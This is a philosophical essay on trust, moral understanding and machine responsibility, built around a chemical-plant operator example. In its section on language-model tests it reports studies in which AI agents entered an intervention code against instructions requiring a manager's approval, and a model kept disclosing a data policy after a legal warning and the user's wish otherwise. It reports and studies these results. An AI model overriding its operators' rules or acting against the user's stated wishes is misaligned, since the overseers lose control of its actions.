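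Most of these examples concern the attitudes of trust and distrust, and a theory could be slightly wrong about those attitudes and still be right about what makes people trustworthy. Elizabeth's change of mind, for example, has no effect on the caterers. Kirton's example is more worrying for the owners of a plant, because it suggests that someone can fully meet an official commitment and still let down the people whose lives are at stake.

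### Obligations, degrees and luck

Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion (2023) define trustworthiness by obligations, and they too leave the motive open. Simion and Willard-Kyle (2023), in *Trust, trustworthiness, and obligation*, set out the account in three steps:

1. A person is *maximally* trustworthy to do something if and only if they have the strongest possible disposition to fulfil their obligations to do it.
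2. The closer a person comes to this maximum, the more trustworthy they are.
3. It is true to call someone simply "trustworthy" if they come close enough for the context.

The strength of a disposition is the probability that a person will, in suitable conditions, do what they are obliged to do. George usually washes the dishes when it is his turn, but he may not if the Eurovision final is on or he has nearly finished a book. Ann may also fail during Eurovision, but she wouldn't skip the dishes for a book, so she is more trustworthy about them than George. Whether she counts as trustworthy, rather than just more trustworthy than George, depends on the setting. We would expect more of her as a professional dishwasher than as a teenager at home, and presumably far more of someone in charge of toxic gas.

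The obligations don't have to be moral. A professional thief could be maximally trustworthy about fulfilling contracts to steal, though not trustworthy in general. Kelp and Simion consider it an advantage that the account also covers institutions and artificial systems.

An operator who shut the plant down every hour would never miss a shutdown that duty required, and so would be maximally trustworthy *to shut the plant down*. The owners therefore also have to consider the obligation to keep it running when nothing is wrong. Before they can compare A with B, they also have to decide what counts as "in suitable conditions", which the definition doesn't settle. Simion and Willard-Kyle mention a man who manages to look after a dog only because his parents go to great lengths to make sure that he does, and they deny that he is trustworthy. A's bonus might be similar to the parents' help, or it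 might be an ordinary condition of work, like the salary without which B wouldn't turn up. The distinction makes little practical difference if the owners are sure that the bonus will always be there and will always reward the right decision, but it matters a great deal if they may have to cut the bonus next year.

A good result can also come about by luck. Carter, in *Trust and Trustworthiness*, treats trusting as a kind of performance, which we can judge as we would an archer's shot. It can succeed, it can show competence, and it can succeed *because* of that competence, which Carter calls being "apt". He thinks philosophers have focused too much on what trusters do and what trusted people are like, and that the same three standards apply to both the truster and the trusted.

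Carter's examples are about repaying a loan. A borrower who means to send the money to the wrong account, but sends it to the right one by mistake, has repaid the loan without showing any trustworthiness. A trustworthy borrower may enter the correct details, only for a computer fault to misdirect the payment. If a second fault happens to correct the first, the money arrives and the borrower has been competent and successful, but the success is due to luck. A trustworthy person may also repay a particular loan only because someone threatened her. Each case falls short because a person who trusts a borrower wants the money to come back through the borrower's trustworthiness. The lender can also be lucky, as when a fool in a village of tricksters happens to pick the one honest inhabitant.

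Carter leaves open whether trustworthiness requires goodwill, so both sides of the dispute can use the standards. The standards give the owners a reason to ask why each night was quiet. If an operator slept through a false alarm, the plant was no worse off, but the operator deserves no credit for leaving it running.

### Friends and minions

Motive-neutral accounts still have to explain why bad motives bother us even when the conduct is perfect. Kelsall (2022), in *'Trusting-to' and 'Trusting-as'*, puts the objection in three cases, two of them with characters from *Dracula*, before trying to answer it:

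- **False Friend.** John tells Charlie a secret, believing that they are close friends. Charlie dislikes John and keeps the secret only because John is rich and well connected. Otherwise he would not keep it.
- **Reliable Minion.** Renfield serves Count Dracula out of fear and a desire for immortality, which are so strong that nothing could ever overcome them.
- **Fallible Friend.** Van Helsing helps Mina and Jonathan Harker out of friendship. In some very unlikely circumstances, someone could persuade him to desert them.

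Charlie meets his commitment, so he seems trustworthy on Hawley's account, and Renfield seems more trustworthy than Van Helsing. Many people would resist both conclusions. A goodwill theory like Baier's avoids them, because neither Charlie nor Renfield has any goodwill.

Kelsall replies that philosophers have concentrated on trusting someone *to* do something, and have overlooked the fact that we also trust people *as* something. His argument goes roughly as follows:

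1. People who trust someone to do something also trust them in some role, for example as a friend, a doctor or a stranger.
2. The task determines which abilities a trustworthy person needs, and the role determines whether they need a particular motive.
3. Friendship requires goodwill, but many other roles don't.
4. So goodwill is a condition of being a trustworthy *friend*, and not of being trustworthy.

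To support the third step, Kelsall describes a beggar who trusts a devout Christian to help him because she has made a vow. He knows she has no particular goodwill towards him and expects her to act out of religious duty. Voters may trust a politician to legalise gay marriage because it was in her manifesto. If she breaks the promise after the election, they can complain of betrayal, even if they always suspected she made it to improve her reputation.

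On this view, Charlie is untrustworthy because John trusted him as a friend. Kelsall accepts that Renfield is in one sense more trustworthy than Van Helsing, since he is more certain to do what his master asks. But Renfield could never be a trustworthy friend, which Kelsall thinks is a richer and better thing to be than a trustworthy minion. He denies that adding roles to Hawley's theory is ad hoc. Nobody objects to the idea that keeping a secret requires Charlie to be able to stay quiet, and being a friend requires a motive in much the same way.

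The cases may persuade us partly because we doubt that Charlie and Renfield are reliable. Charlie would talk if John lost his money, so John has a practical reason to worry as well as a reason to feel hurt. Kelsall rules out this doubt about Renfield by stipulating that nothing can overcome his fear, but such a fear is hard to believe in, and in Bram Stoker's novel Renfield does fail his master. Kelsall also argues that goodwill usually lasts better than fear because it needs less upkeep. Dracula has to keep Renfield frightened and keep him hoping for immortality. If this is why we prefer Van Helsing, we prefer him because we expect him to be more reliable, and we would need evidence to know whether friends are more reliable than frightened servants.

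Still, John's reaction can't be only about risk. Even if he were certain of staying rich, he would be hurt to learn why Charlie kept quiet, and Kelsall's explanation of this seems right. It also explains what Hardin's theory left out about the sexist employer, who pays the women properly but fails them as an employer, if that role includes a certain respect for employees. That condition is the weak point in Kelsall's reply, because someone has to say which motives belong to which role. If we could add a motive whenever a case made us uneasy, the theory would fit any case.

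### The operator and the surgeon

The reply mostly succeeds for the plant operator. An operator has duties such as watching the instruments and shutting the plant down when, and only when, there is danger. If A carries these out as dependably as anyone could, it is hard to say what A lacks *as an operator*. The townspeople might be upset to hear about the bonus, particularly if A lives among them and has always talked as though their safety came first. They would then have a complaint against A as a neighbour, much like John's complaint against Charlie, but not about how A runs the plant.

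The surgeon is less straightforward, because patients trust surgeons both to operate well and to say honestly whether an operation is needed. A surgeon who works for the money may operate superbly, but the fee is also a temptation to recommend unnecessary operations, and few patients can check the advice. Even so, the role may not require concern for the patient, because a surgeon who never recommends an unnecessary operation, out of professional pride or even fear of a lawsuit, seems trustworthy enough. Patients need advice that isn't influenced by the fee, and concern for patients is only one of the things that can secure it. Someone who thinks that caring about patients is part of being a doctor will disagree, and Kelsall's theory doesn't settle the question.

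Commitments and roles may also fail to determine what a person should do. Shemmer imagines that you agree to look after your friends' baby for two hours. You have told them that you must catch a train to London soon afterwards for an important meeting, but they don't come back and you can't reach them. You could miss the meeting, leave the baby with a new neighbour you don't know well, or take her with you. The spirit of your commitment rules out some choices, such as selling the baby, but none of these three. Goodwill doesn't determine the choice either, because people have different ideas about what is good for someone. Shemmer proposes, before some refinements, that you should do what your friends would have wanted, given their aim, if they had foreseen the situation.

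The operator is in the same position when the instruments contradict each other in a way that no manual covers. In principle A could follow Shemmer's rule for money. But the bonus terms can't cover every situation any more than the manual can, and when they don't, A's only motive gives A no reason to prefer one decision to another. B's concern for the town at least gives B a reason to look for the right decision, but B can't tell from that concern alone whether a small chance of a leak justifies sending several thousand people out onto the roads in the dark.

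## Moral understanding

To decide well on a night that no manual covers, Operator B needs moral understanding as well as concern for the town. The best-known account of moral understanding comes from Alison Hills, who set it out in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) and restated it in *Moral Testimony* (2013). Let p be a moral claim, such as that it was wrong to read your sister's diary, and let q be the reason why it is true, say that she wrote it for nobody but herself. To understand why p, you have to judge correctly that p and that q is the reason. You must also be able, in the right sort of circumstances, to:

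- follow someone else's explanation of why p;
- explain why p in your own words;
- conclude from q that p, or that p is probably true;
- draw the right conclusion in a similar case where the facts are a little different;
- give q as the explanation when told that p; and
- give the right explanation in the similar case.

Reading your sister's messages over her shoulder might be wrong for the same reason as reading her diary. If she had handed you the diary and asked what you thought of it, that reason would no longer apply, and reading it would not be wrong. A child who has only learned that diaries are off limits has a true moral belief, but may read the messages without hesitation.

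You can also get a correct verdict by asking someone. If a friend with good judgement tells you it is wrong to eat meat, and she is right, Hills accepts that you may come to know it. But you can't pick up the six abilities this way. They are more like knowing how to ride a bicycle, which takes practice.

Taking someone's word can still be sensible. Hills discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who sincerely opposes sexism but is bad at spotting all but the crudest cases. When women call a man sexist and Peter can't see why, Jones thinks he should believe them. He will probably be right more often than if he relied on his own judgment. An operator like Peter might do well as long as there was someone to ask, but there may be nobody to ask at three in the morning with minutes to decide.

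Some philosophers think that moral understanding is only a kind of knowledge, the ability to know right from wrong. They find Hills's list too narrow, partly because it leaves out what people learn from first-hand experience. A man who was bullied at school may recognise cruelty instantly, even in forms new to him, and still be very bad at explaining what is wrong with it. It would be odd to say that he doesn't understand cruelty. But he couldn't pass on his ability by telling others which acts are cruel, and for Hills the most important question is whether understanding differs from ordinary knowledge in this way. The plant's owners don't need to settle the rest of the dispute. They need an operator who gets new cases right, and one who can also explain a decision is easier to check.

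### The argument from discretion

Baier's point that trust leaves people some discretion suggests an argument for requiring moral understanding in dangerous jobs:

1. No set of instructions covers every situation that can arise in a dangerous task.
2. When the instructions run out, the agent has to use discretion.
3. To use discretion well, the agent has to grasp what the task is for.
4. Part of the point of a dangerous task is to protect people, and grasping this properly takes moral understanding.
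5. So a trustworthy agent for a dangerous task needs moral understanding.

The first three steps are plausible even for harmless jobs. Baier's postmen in Greek villages and small Austrian towns told her what was in her mail as they handed it over. This was not part of a postman's normal job, but because they knew her plans, they could deliver to her new address without instructions.

Baier's example of a babysitter who repaints the nursery purple is a problem for the third step. He may know that the job is for the child's benefit, and he might even be right that the child would like purple, but he is mistaken about what the parents left him to decide. Similarly, a friend you confide in is supposed to listen, and she would be interfering if she rang your boss to sort out your troubles. Baier thought that normal people pick up the cues that mark such limits. Good discretion therefore takes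 a grasp of a task's limits as well as its purpose. An operator who saw only that the job was to protect the town might conclude that the plant should never reopen, and wreck the controls.

The second step is doubtful for a different reason. The owners can write one rule to cover every case the other rules leave out, such as "if in doubt, shut down", and an agent who follows it needs much less discretion. This works well when one option is nearly always safe, as stopping usually is for a train. It works less well at the plant, where people learn to ignore the alarm after needless shutdowns, and it fails when a mistake in either direction could be catastrophic.

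The fourth step is too strong. An operator can know that the shutdown exists to keep gas out of the streets, and act on that knowledge, without understanding why poisoning people is wrong. That is probably enough in most emergencies, but not when protecting some people endangers others, because the operator then has to decide how much risk to impose on whom. The argument makes a good case for moral understanding in decisions like these, but not in every task that could kill someone.

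### Petrov's decision

People often give Stanislav Petrov as an example of moral judgement that no machine could have supplied. On the night of 26 September 1983, he was the duty officer at a command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov's job was to report an attack to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He told them it was a false alarm, and he was right. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches.

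In interviews, Petrov gave mostly technical reasons. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles. The warning system was new, and he didn't fully trust it. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He also admitted that he had put the odds of a real attack at about fifty-fifty. In at least one interview, he added that he had not been willing to take responsibility for starting a third world war. He gave these accounts years later, so they may be tidier than his thoughts that night.

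If the technical doubts explain what Petrov did, he was a competent officer who noticed that the evidence didn't fit together. Operator A could have done the same for a bonus, and a machine could have done it if its designers had made it wait for radar confirmation and compare the size of the attack with what they expected.

But at odds of fifty-fifty, technical doubt didn't settle what Petrov should report. He still had to compare two possible mistakes. A false report might have started a nuclear war. Silence about a real attack would have lost his country precious minutes, though five missiles could not have destroyed it. Deciding which mistake is worse is a moral judgement, and his unwillingness to start a war suggests that he made one. The case is good evidence that instructions don't cover every situation, and that it matters who is on duty when they don't. Petrov himself thought his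 civilian training had helped, because his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders. The case is weaker evidence that only an agent with moral understanding could have made the right decision, because someone could have made the same judgement beforehand and written it into his instructions.

### Rules and right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) that machines can't exercise moral judgement. They wrote mainly about autonomous weapons, but their arguments apply to other dangerous work.

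Some people argue that good moral judgement can't be written out as a list of rules, because following any such list will be plainly wrong in some cases. They conclude that if a machine can only follow the rules its programmers gave it, it can't have good moral judgement.

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that people also struggle to write down rules for playing Go like an expert, yet AI systems have become expert at it. A system could likewise learn from many examples of moral judgements, without anyone stating the rules behind them. This is a good answer to the assumption about programmers. But a program can learn Go by playing millions of games because each game has a winner, whereas moral decisions have no agreed score. A system trained on people's verdicts learns to match them, and might do so without learning the reasons for them.

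Purves and his co-authors also argue that even a machine whose moral judgments were always correct would not act for the right reasons. They imagine a racist who joins the army in a just war because he wants to kill members of a group he hates. He follows the rules of war, but something still seems wrong with sending him. A machine would not share his hatred, but they think it would also fail to act for good reasons, because it lacks the kind of mental life that acting for a reason requires.

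Hills draws a similar distinction between right action and *morally worthy* action, which is doing the right thing for the right reasons. Kant contrasted a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of duty with one who does it out of self-interest. Hills adds a person who gives correct change only because someone said it was right. This person may have good motives but, in her view, doesn't act on the reasons that make the action right.

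However, the customers get the same change from all three. Suppose a machine would handle 999 out of 1,000 emergencies correctly, and the best human operator 990. Choosing the human because their reasons are better would mean nine more disasters, which would be hard to justify to the people living downwind. Reasons might still decide between two candidates with equal results. They would also matter if they showed what an agent was likely to do in an untested emergency. The racist soldier worries us partly because we doubt he would follow the rules when he could get away with breaking them.

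### Tests on language models

Researchers have begun to test whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, respond to moral reasons or only produce acceptable answers. In 2026 a group from Google DeepMind and several universities published a proposal in *Nature* for telling the two apart. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of one author's university, the group distinguishes moral *performance*, which is producing morally appropriate answers, from moral *competence*, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

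*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three difficulties that the proposal describes. The first, the "facsimile problem", is that a model may be reproducing patterns from its training data instead of reasoning. Models have probably read the standard test questions and the experts' commentary on them, so testers need new questions that are hard to answer by imitation. The second is that many considerations bear on a moral question and many others don't. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but usually not when you are planning her surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. The group therefore wants testers to vary both the relevant and the irrelevant details, much as Hills asks whether a person can handle similar cases. The third is that moral norms differ between cultures, and a model may answer from several incompatible standpoints.

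Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*. They took 200 dilemmas, half from everyday life and half of a kind AI agents might face, each with one reason for acting and one against. A simulated user asked a model for advice. In some conversations the user later added something irrelevant about the weather, and in others something relevant. For example, a guest thinking of exposing a resort's unethical practices might mention having no wifi and leaving in two hours. The researchers also varied the order of the two reasons, whether they came in one message or two, and whether the user had stated a view. This made 48,000 conversations with four models. Another model scored the advice from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"). On a sample, its scores exactly matched those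 of human raters 86% of the time.

The remarks about the weather made no difference. Relevant additions moved the advice in the right direction, by up to 0.66 points on average in the everyday dilemmas. But reversing the order of the two reasons flipped the recommendation in 13–22% of cases, depending on the model, often towards whichever reason came last. Splitting the reasons between two messages changed it in 10–24%. Three of the four models also leaned slightly towards the user's opinion.

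A model that weighed the reasons on their merits shouldn't change its advice when only their order changes. But the researchers chose dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree, and when the reasons are almost balanced, a small influence can change the verdict. People, too, are often swayed by what they heard last. The success with relevant details is also less impressive than it looks, because some of those details were practical. A model can recognise that a guest without wifi can't easily post an exposé and still not understand why posting it would be right.

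The owners of a chemical plant might learn more from *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026). In one of its three scenarios, an AI agent detects a leak at an industrial site. Its instructions forbid it to intervene without a manager's approval, but an engineer asks it to enter the intervention code at once. The other two involve selling an upgrade to a confused elderly customer and answering a question about a company's data policy. The researchers wrote each scenario at five levels of seriousness, and each level in five wordings with the same facts. The worst leak would poison a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times on each of nine models.

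Rewording a scenario without changing its seriousness changed how often one model took the action by 99 percentage points, and for eight of the nine models the largest change was more than 50 points. Rising stakes had a more consistent effect. In the leak scenario, every model that wasn't already intervening almost every time did so more often as the harm grew. So the models responded to the severity of the harm, but many of them also responded strongly to irrelevant changes in wording.

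Libert and colleagues also scored each model's coherence from 0 to 1, based on how consistent it was across wordings, how orderly its response was to rising stakes, how decisive it was, and whether it did the right thing once extra information had settled the dilemma. Llama 3.3 scored 1.00 on the leak but only 0.36 on the data policy, so success in one job did not reliably predict success in another. A high score also doesn't require moral understanding. Several models did well on the leak by siding with the engineer regardless of how much harm was at stake and changing course when the extra information called for it, which a short list of rules could also do. The researchers accept this limit, describing coherence as a floor and not a moral target.

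Firmness caused a different failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always gave the customer a direct answer about the data policy. In some runs it insisted on answering even after the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had asked to read the policy online. Openness is usually good, but in those runs, as with the purple nursery, nobody wanted what the agent provided.

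*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), however, argues that researchers have overstated the models' failures, partly because open-ended questions don't bring out everything a model can offer. When leading models wrote marking schemes for the moral analysis of a case, their schemes included 83–89% of the considerations in schemes written by people. This is good evidence that the models can identify what matters. It doesn't contradict the results on rewording, because a system may list the right considerations when asked and still fail to act on them consistently. If Controller C relied on a language model, the owners would be wise to test it on the same emergency in several different wordings before trusting its results.

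### An agent that learns reasons

Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, tries to make reasons part of an agent's design. The agent learns by trial and error, with numerical rewards, to carry a package across a narrow bridge. People may be standing on the bridge, and others may have fallen into the river, where they will soon drown. A separate reasoning unit contains rules that link facts to obligations:

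- If a person is in the water, rescue them.
- If a person is on the bridge, don't push them off.

Each is a "default" rule, which holds unless something more important overrides it. The unit checks which of the facts are present and works out the agent's obligations. If the agent can't meet both, a ranking of the rules determines which comes first. Other parts of the system then make the agent comply. One can block moves that would push someone off the bridge, and another, trained for the purpose, can carry out rescues, delaying the delivery if necessary.

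The agent doesn't start with the right rules. At first it may carry its package past a drowning person. A "moral judge", which could be a group of people with a stake in the system, then tells the agent that it had a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds the rule. It can learn the ranking the same way.

Dargasz built a prototype that learned its obligations from this feedback and met them in simulated bridge worlds. But the judge was a rule-based program, so the experiments don't show how well the agent would learn from people who disagree with each other or give muddled advice.

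The design has some of the abilities on Hills's list. The agent draws conclusions from reasons, its rules apply wherever the same facts recur, and anyone can look up the rule that made it stop. The agent has more trouble when the facts are new. A person hanging from the railing is neither on the bridge nor in the water, so with only these two rules the agent would continue its delivery until the judge corrected it. Someone who understood why drowning people need help would stop. At a chemical plant, the correction might come only after a gas release, unless the owners had thought to simulate that emergency first.

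## Remorse and conscious feeling

When the package-carrying agent that Dargasz designed leaves someone to drown, a moral judge corrects it and the agent adds a rule. A person who walked past a drowning stranger might also resolve to do better, but we would expect her to be horrified as well. Some philosophers think this capacity for horror matters for trust, because an agent that can't be horrified by what it has done can't answer for it either.

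Much of the argument comes from the philosopher Raimond Gaita, who in *The irreducible humanity of others* describes remorse as "a bewildered, horrified realisation of what one has become" through wronging someone. In a passage quoted in Backström's *Minstrel Shows and Murderous Tautologies* (2026), Gaita compares remorse with grief, as both make us recognise another person's reality through shock, whether at wronging her or at losing her.

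Suppose Operator A sleeps through a gas alarm, and the gas permanently damages the lungs of a boy on his paper round. Remorse would be about the boy and what A did to him, but A may have other feelings that resemble it. A may fear prison, but that fear would disappear if a power cut had wiped the plant's records. A may regret the accident, but so may everyone in town, and A's regret might be mostly about losing the bonus. A may also feel shame, which is about how A looks, to other people or to A, and makes people want to hide.

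People who feel remorse are also unusually hard to console. A man who is ashamed that he can't read may feel better when he learns how many other adults can't. But it would be grotesque for A to take comfort in hearing that other operators have injured children too. Gaita says the idea of a fellowship of the guilty is material for satire.

Gaita denies that remorse is an emotion whose practical function is to make people repudiate what they did. The plant's owners would care about that function, because they want A never to sleep on shift again. Gaita can accept that remorse often has this effect. But A could also stay awake without remorse, by drinking more coffee and setting a second alarm.

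### Resentment and acknowledgement

P. F. Strawson, from whom Holton took the participant stance, included remorse in a wider account of responsibility. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) he pointed out that someone who treads on my hand by accident may hurt me just as much as someone who does it out of contempt, but I resent only the second person. Strawson called resentment, gratitude and forgiveness "reactive attitudes" because they are reactions to the good or ill will that people show us. He also included indignation on behalf of others, and guilt and remorse about our own conduct.

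Strawson contrasted these with an "objective" attitude, in which we see a person as someone to manage, cure or train. The owners take this attitude if they only send A on a course about staying alert. The boy's parents will probably want more, because they resent what A did and expect A to acknowledge it as a wrong to their son. For Strawson, holding A responsible largely means being open to this resentment and expecting this acknowledgement.

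If Controller C had caused the injury, the parents might be just as angry, but it is unclear what acknowledgement they could expect.

### Sparrow's argument

According to *Raimond Gaita and the Understanding of Morality*, Gaita thinks that a situation raises a moral problem only if we could make sense of someone feeling genuine remorse over it. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, applied this idea to machines, and Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, restated the argument. It goes roughly like this:

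1. An agent can be responsible for an act only if it is conceivable that the agent could feel remorse for it.
2. An agent's remorse is conceivable only if there could be a difference between real remorse and a mere semblance of it, such as irritation at the consequences.
3. We draw this distinction by means of expressive faces, bodies and tones of voice.
4. Machines don't have faces and bodies that are expressive in this way.
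5. So machines can't be responsible for what they do.

Sparrow and Flenady add that we must be able to imagine punishing the agent, and feeling remorse ourselves if we had blamed it unjustly. They ask what it would mean to say that a thing resembling a filing cabinet was feeling remorse, and how we could find out whether it was.

The claim about faces is the most doubtful. A woman whose paralysis leaves her able only to blink can feel remorse and tell us about it one letter at a time. Sparrow might reply that we understand her because she has shared a human life with us, but then her history matters more than her face. We also judge remorse by what people do over months. If A goes on visiting the boy long after the court case, we learn more from that than from A's expression in the dock. Sparrow and Flenady insist that no amount of behaviour could establish that a machine feels something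 rather than pretending to, but a face can't establish it beyond doubt either, because actors can cry when they need to.

Relying on what we can conceive is also risky. Gaita thinks that white slaveowners in the American South found it unintelligible that they could wrong the people they enslaved, and so could not feel remorse for it. Backström argues instead that they knew their victims were fully human and denied it to protect themselves from remorse. Machines are not in the position of enslaved people, whose humanity was evident to anyone willing to see it. But if Gaita is right about the slaveowners, people can find someone's inner life inconceivable because of a fault in themselves. Sparrow and Flenady say that their claims are about how the concept of remorse works, whatever anyone can imagine. That would answer the worry if we already agreed that the concept requires an expressive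 face.

### The "Life-support" app

Sparrow supports his view with a story about advice. Adam's father, Zack, is in a coma after a car accident. If Adam tells the doctors to stop treatment, Zack will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If they continue, Zack will probably live another ten years with a reduced quality of life. Adam loves his father and can't decide. He installs an app, trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, that predicts very accurately what a panel of experts would advise. He does what it suggests and sleeps easily that night.

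Most readers will feel something has gone wrong. Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to work out his mortgage payments, and Charles, who leaves his car at a garage a friend recommends. Nobody thinks Brian is shallow for not doing the sums himself, because anyone could do them for him. Adam's decision is personal in a way that Brian's isn't. If Adam later feels remorse, he will feel it for what he decided, not for what the app worked out.

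Sparrow accepts that people can give each other moral advice, but he thinks its weight depends partly on who gives it. A woman who once had to make the same decision about her own father can "stand behind" her words because of the life she has lived. The same words might be banal on a tea towel, and an app has no life that could give them weight.

Gogoshin (2023), in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, replies with another version of the story, in which an AI system called Hal has observed Adam long enough to predict most of his choices. Adam is too distressed to decide, time is short, and nobody else knows him or his father well enough to help. He asks Hal, knowing that he'll have to live with the decision himself. Adam seems much less foolish in this version. Gogoshin also thinks that someone might rightly take a message on a tea towel to heart while knowing nothing about who put it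 there.

Sparrow could accept much of this. Hal tells Adam which choice best fits Adam's own values, which is close to a factual prediction. In both versions the decision remains Adam's. The same is roughly true of the plant's owners when they choose a controller. If they install C and it fails, they can't escape responsibility by pointing to its test results.

Gogoshin has another reply that bears more directly on machines that act rather than advise. People usually do wrong through selfishness, impulsiveness, weakness of will or inattention, and much less often because they face a true dilemma. Remorse helps people correct these failings. A machine may not need remorse, since it may be able to detect what matters morally and be moved by it without being able to feel remorse. Gogoshin offers this only as a possibility, but Sparrow's argument doesn't rule it out.

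### The responsibility gap and the testimony gap

If a machine can't be responsible for a death, perhaps nobody is. Andreas Matthias called this problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004. Sparrow developed it in 2007 with an example that The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* discusses. An autonomous weapon deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers took care and warned that it might attack the wrong targets. The officer who sent it out didn't control what it chose to do. The weapon can't suffer, so Sparrow thinks we can't punish it. He finds this intolerable because we owe it even to our enemies that someone accept responsibility for their deaths.

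Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller answer that autonomous weapons are engineered products, which always carry some risk. If a bridge can withstand a once-in-500-years storm and a worse one destroys it, there may be nobody to blame. They would allow an autonomous weapon if it put civilians at less risk than human soldiers would, and if the risk were as low as technology could make it. The Gradient's essay objects that this reasoning doesn't cover machines that make moral choices. If an unusually well-trained battalion met the same safety standard, we would still blame a soldier in it who committed a war crime.

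Controller C seems more like the bridge if it only has to recognise a runaway reaction, and more like the soldier if it has to decide whom to put at risk. Either way, the owners can agree beforehand who will explain a failure and compensate the victims. That agreement doesn't make the person deserve blame for a failure they couldn't have prevented.

Sparrow and Flenady think that there is also a "testimony gap". They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something commits you to defending it with reasons and acting accordingly. A two-year-old who says the house is on fire but makes no move to leave hasn't grasped what she is saying. Brandom also describes a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. We can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as we could from a light sensor, but the parrot hasn't committed itself to anything. Sparrow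 and Flenady argue that the same is true of AI systems. If machines can't be responsible for their acts, they can't be responsible for assertions either, so a person has to vouch for what they produce. This step needs only the conclusion that machines aren't responsible, which other philosophers reach without the claim about faces.

Sparrow and Flenady go too far when they write that a machine's output would be worthless as evidence without someone to vouch for it. A smoke alarm gives people a reason to leave the building even if they don't know who made it, and the parrot example is consistent with this, because a reliable correlation is evidence. The argument does show that someone should be answerable for the claim that C's readings are reliable. They say this person needn't be able to explain how C works. It may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has seen it work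 reliably over time.

### Responsibility without remorse

Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, starts from Strawson but concludes that some robots could be responsible. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house, but stays in a sports bar watching the end of a match. His friend's resentment stings, and next time he turns up. He may have learned that promises matter, or only that his friend gets angry. Other people can't tell which, and they rarely ask when someone behaves well. Gogoshin argues that our practices of praise and blame require only that an agent can follow moral norms reliably, so a robot that can do this would be a responsible agent.

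This makes responsibility too easy for some agents and too hard for others. Gogoshin says that adults who consistently break moral norms lack the relevant capacity, which seems to imply that a lifelong swindler isn't responsible for his swindles. Gogoshin also admits that a robot couldn't feel guilt or be hurt by blame, and that merely acting sorry would probably not satisfy the person blaming it. The boy's parents would therefore still lack what they wanted.

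In *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, Tigard (2021) also argues that we can hold machines responsible in some ways. As Gogoshin summarises the view, responsibility has three forms. We can attribute an act to an agent's character, ask the agent to answer for its judgement, or hold the agent accountable for the regard it showed others. A machine might qualify in one way and fail in another. For example, if C kept an accurate record of what led to each decision, investigators could learn why it delayed a shutdown, even though C had no regard for the boy. Tigard also mentions in the notes that we fine corporations, although a company is hardly capable of the right emotional response.

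The Gradient's essay proposes "machine guilt" to replace some of what remorse does in people. A machine would need to represent that it had acted wrongly and how serious the wrong was, and this would have to change how it assessed such acts in future. None of this requires pain. Gaita would surely deny that it was remorse, since it only corrects errors. But correcting errors is what the owners need from C after a near miss, and they could test whether the mechanism worked.

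### Moral zombies

A philosopher might drop the demand for remorse and still require a trustworthy agent to feel something. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, makes the case that moral agency requires sentience, by which she means at least the capacity for pleasure and pain. Her main argument has four steps:

1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons, such as the fact that an act would hurt someone.
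2. To act for this reason, it must understand what it is to be hurt.
3. Only a being that has felt something like pain can understand this.
4. So only a being that can feel is a moral agent.

Véliz illustrates this with "moral zombies", imaginary creatures that behave exactly like us but have no experiences. If you ask a zombie to stop standing on your foot because it hurts, it will step off. But she doubts that it is responding to your reason, since it has no idea what hurting is like. She adds that you don't need to have felt every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour.

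Véliz also has a practical worry. A programmer who wants a machine not to make people suffer might tell it not to make them cry, and it would then refuse to vaccinate children. An exception for vaccinations would fix that case, but any list of rules will miss cases nobody thought of. This is a good reason to be careful with Controller C, but it isn't an argument about zombies, because a moral zombie behaves exactly as we do and so would vaccinate the children. The worry is that real machines without feelings won't behave like us, and we can only find out whether they do by examining their behavior.

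The neuroscientist Michael Graziano made a similar prediction in a 2023 essay for the *Wall Street Journal*, arguing that AI systems without consciousness would be sociopaths. He thinks people can cooperate partly because they recognise one another as conscious, and that a machine without consciousness would lack this basis for caring about anyone. But human sociopaths are conscious, so their problem can't be a lack of consciousness. Véliz discusses psychopaths for this reason, and says feeling is necessary but not sufficient for moral agency.

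Graziano's own theory also weakens the contrast between feeling and function. He holds that the brain builds a simplified model of its own attention, that this model makes us believe we are conscious, and that we use similar models to understand other people. A machine could have models like these, and engineers could test for them without settling whether it felt anything. The models wouldn't guarantee kindness, since a con artist must also understand his victim's mind very well.

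Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders took the opposite view to Véliz in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), which defended a "mind-less morality". They defined an agent as something that interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. An agent is a moral agent if it can cause moral good or evil. They separated this from responsibility, which requires the right mental states. A search-and-rescue dog may think it is playing a game and deserve no moral credit for saving a life, but they still considered it a moral agent.

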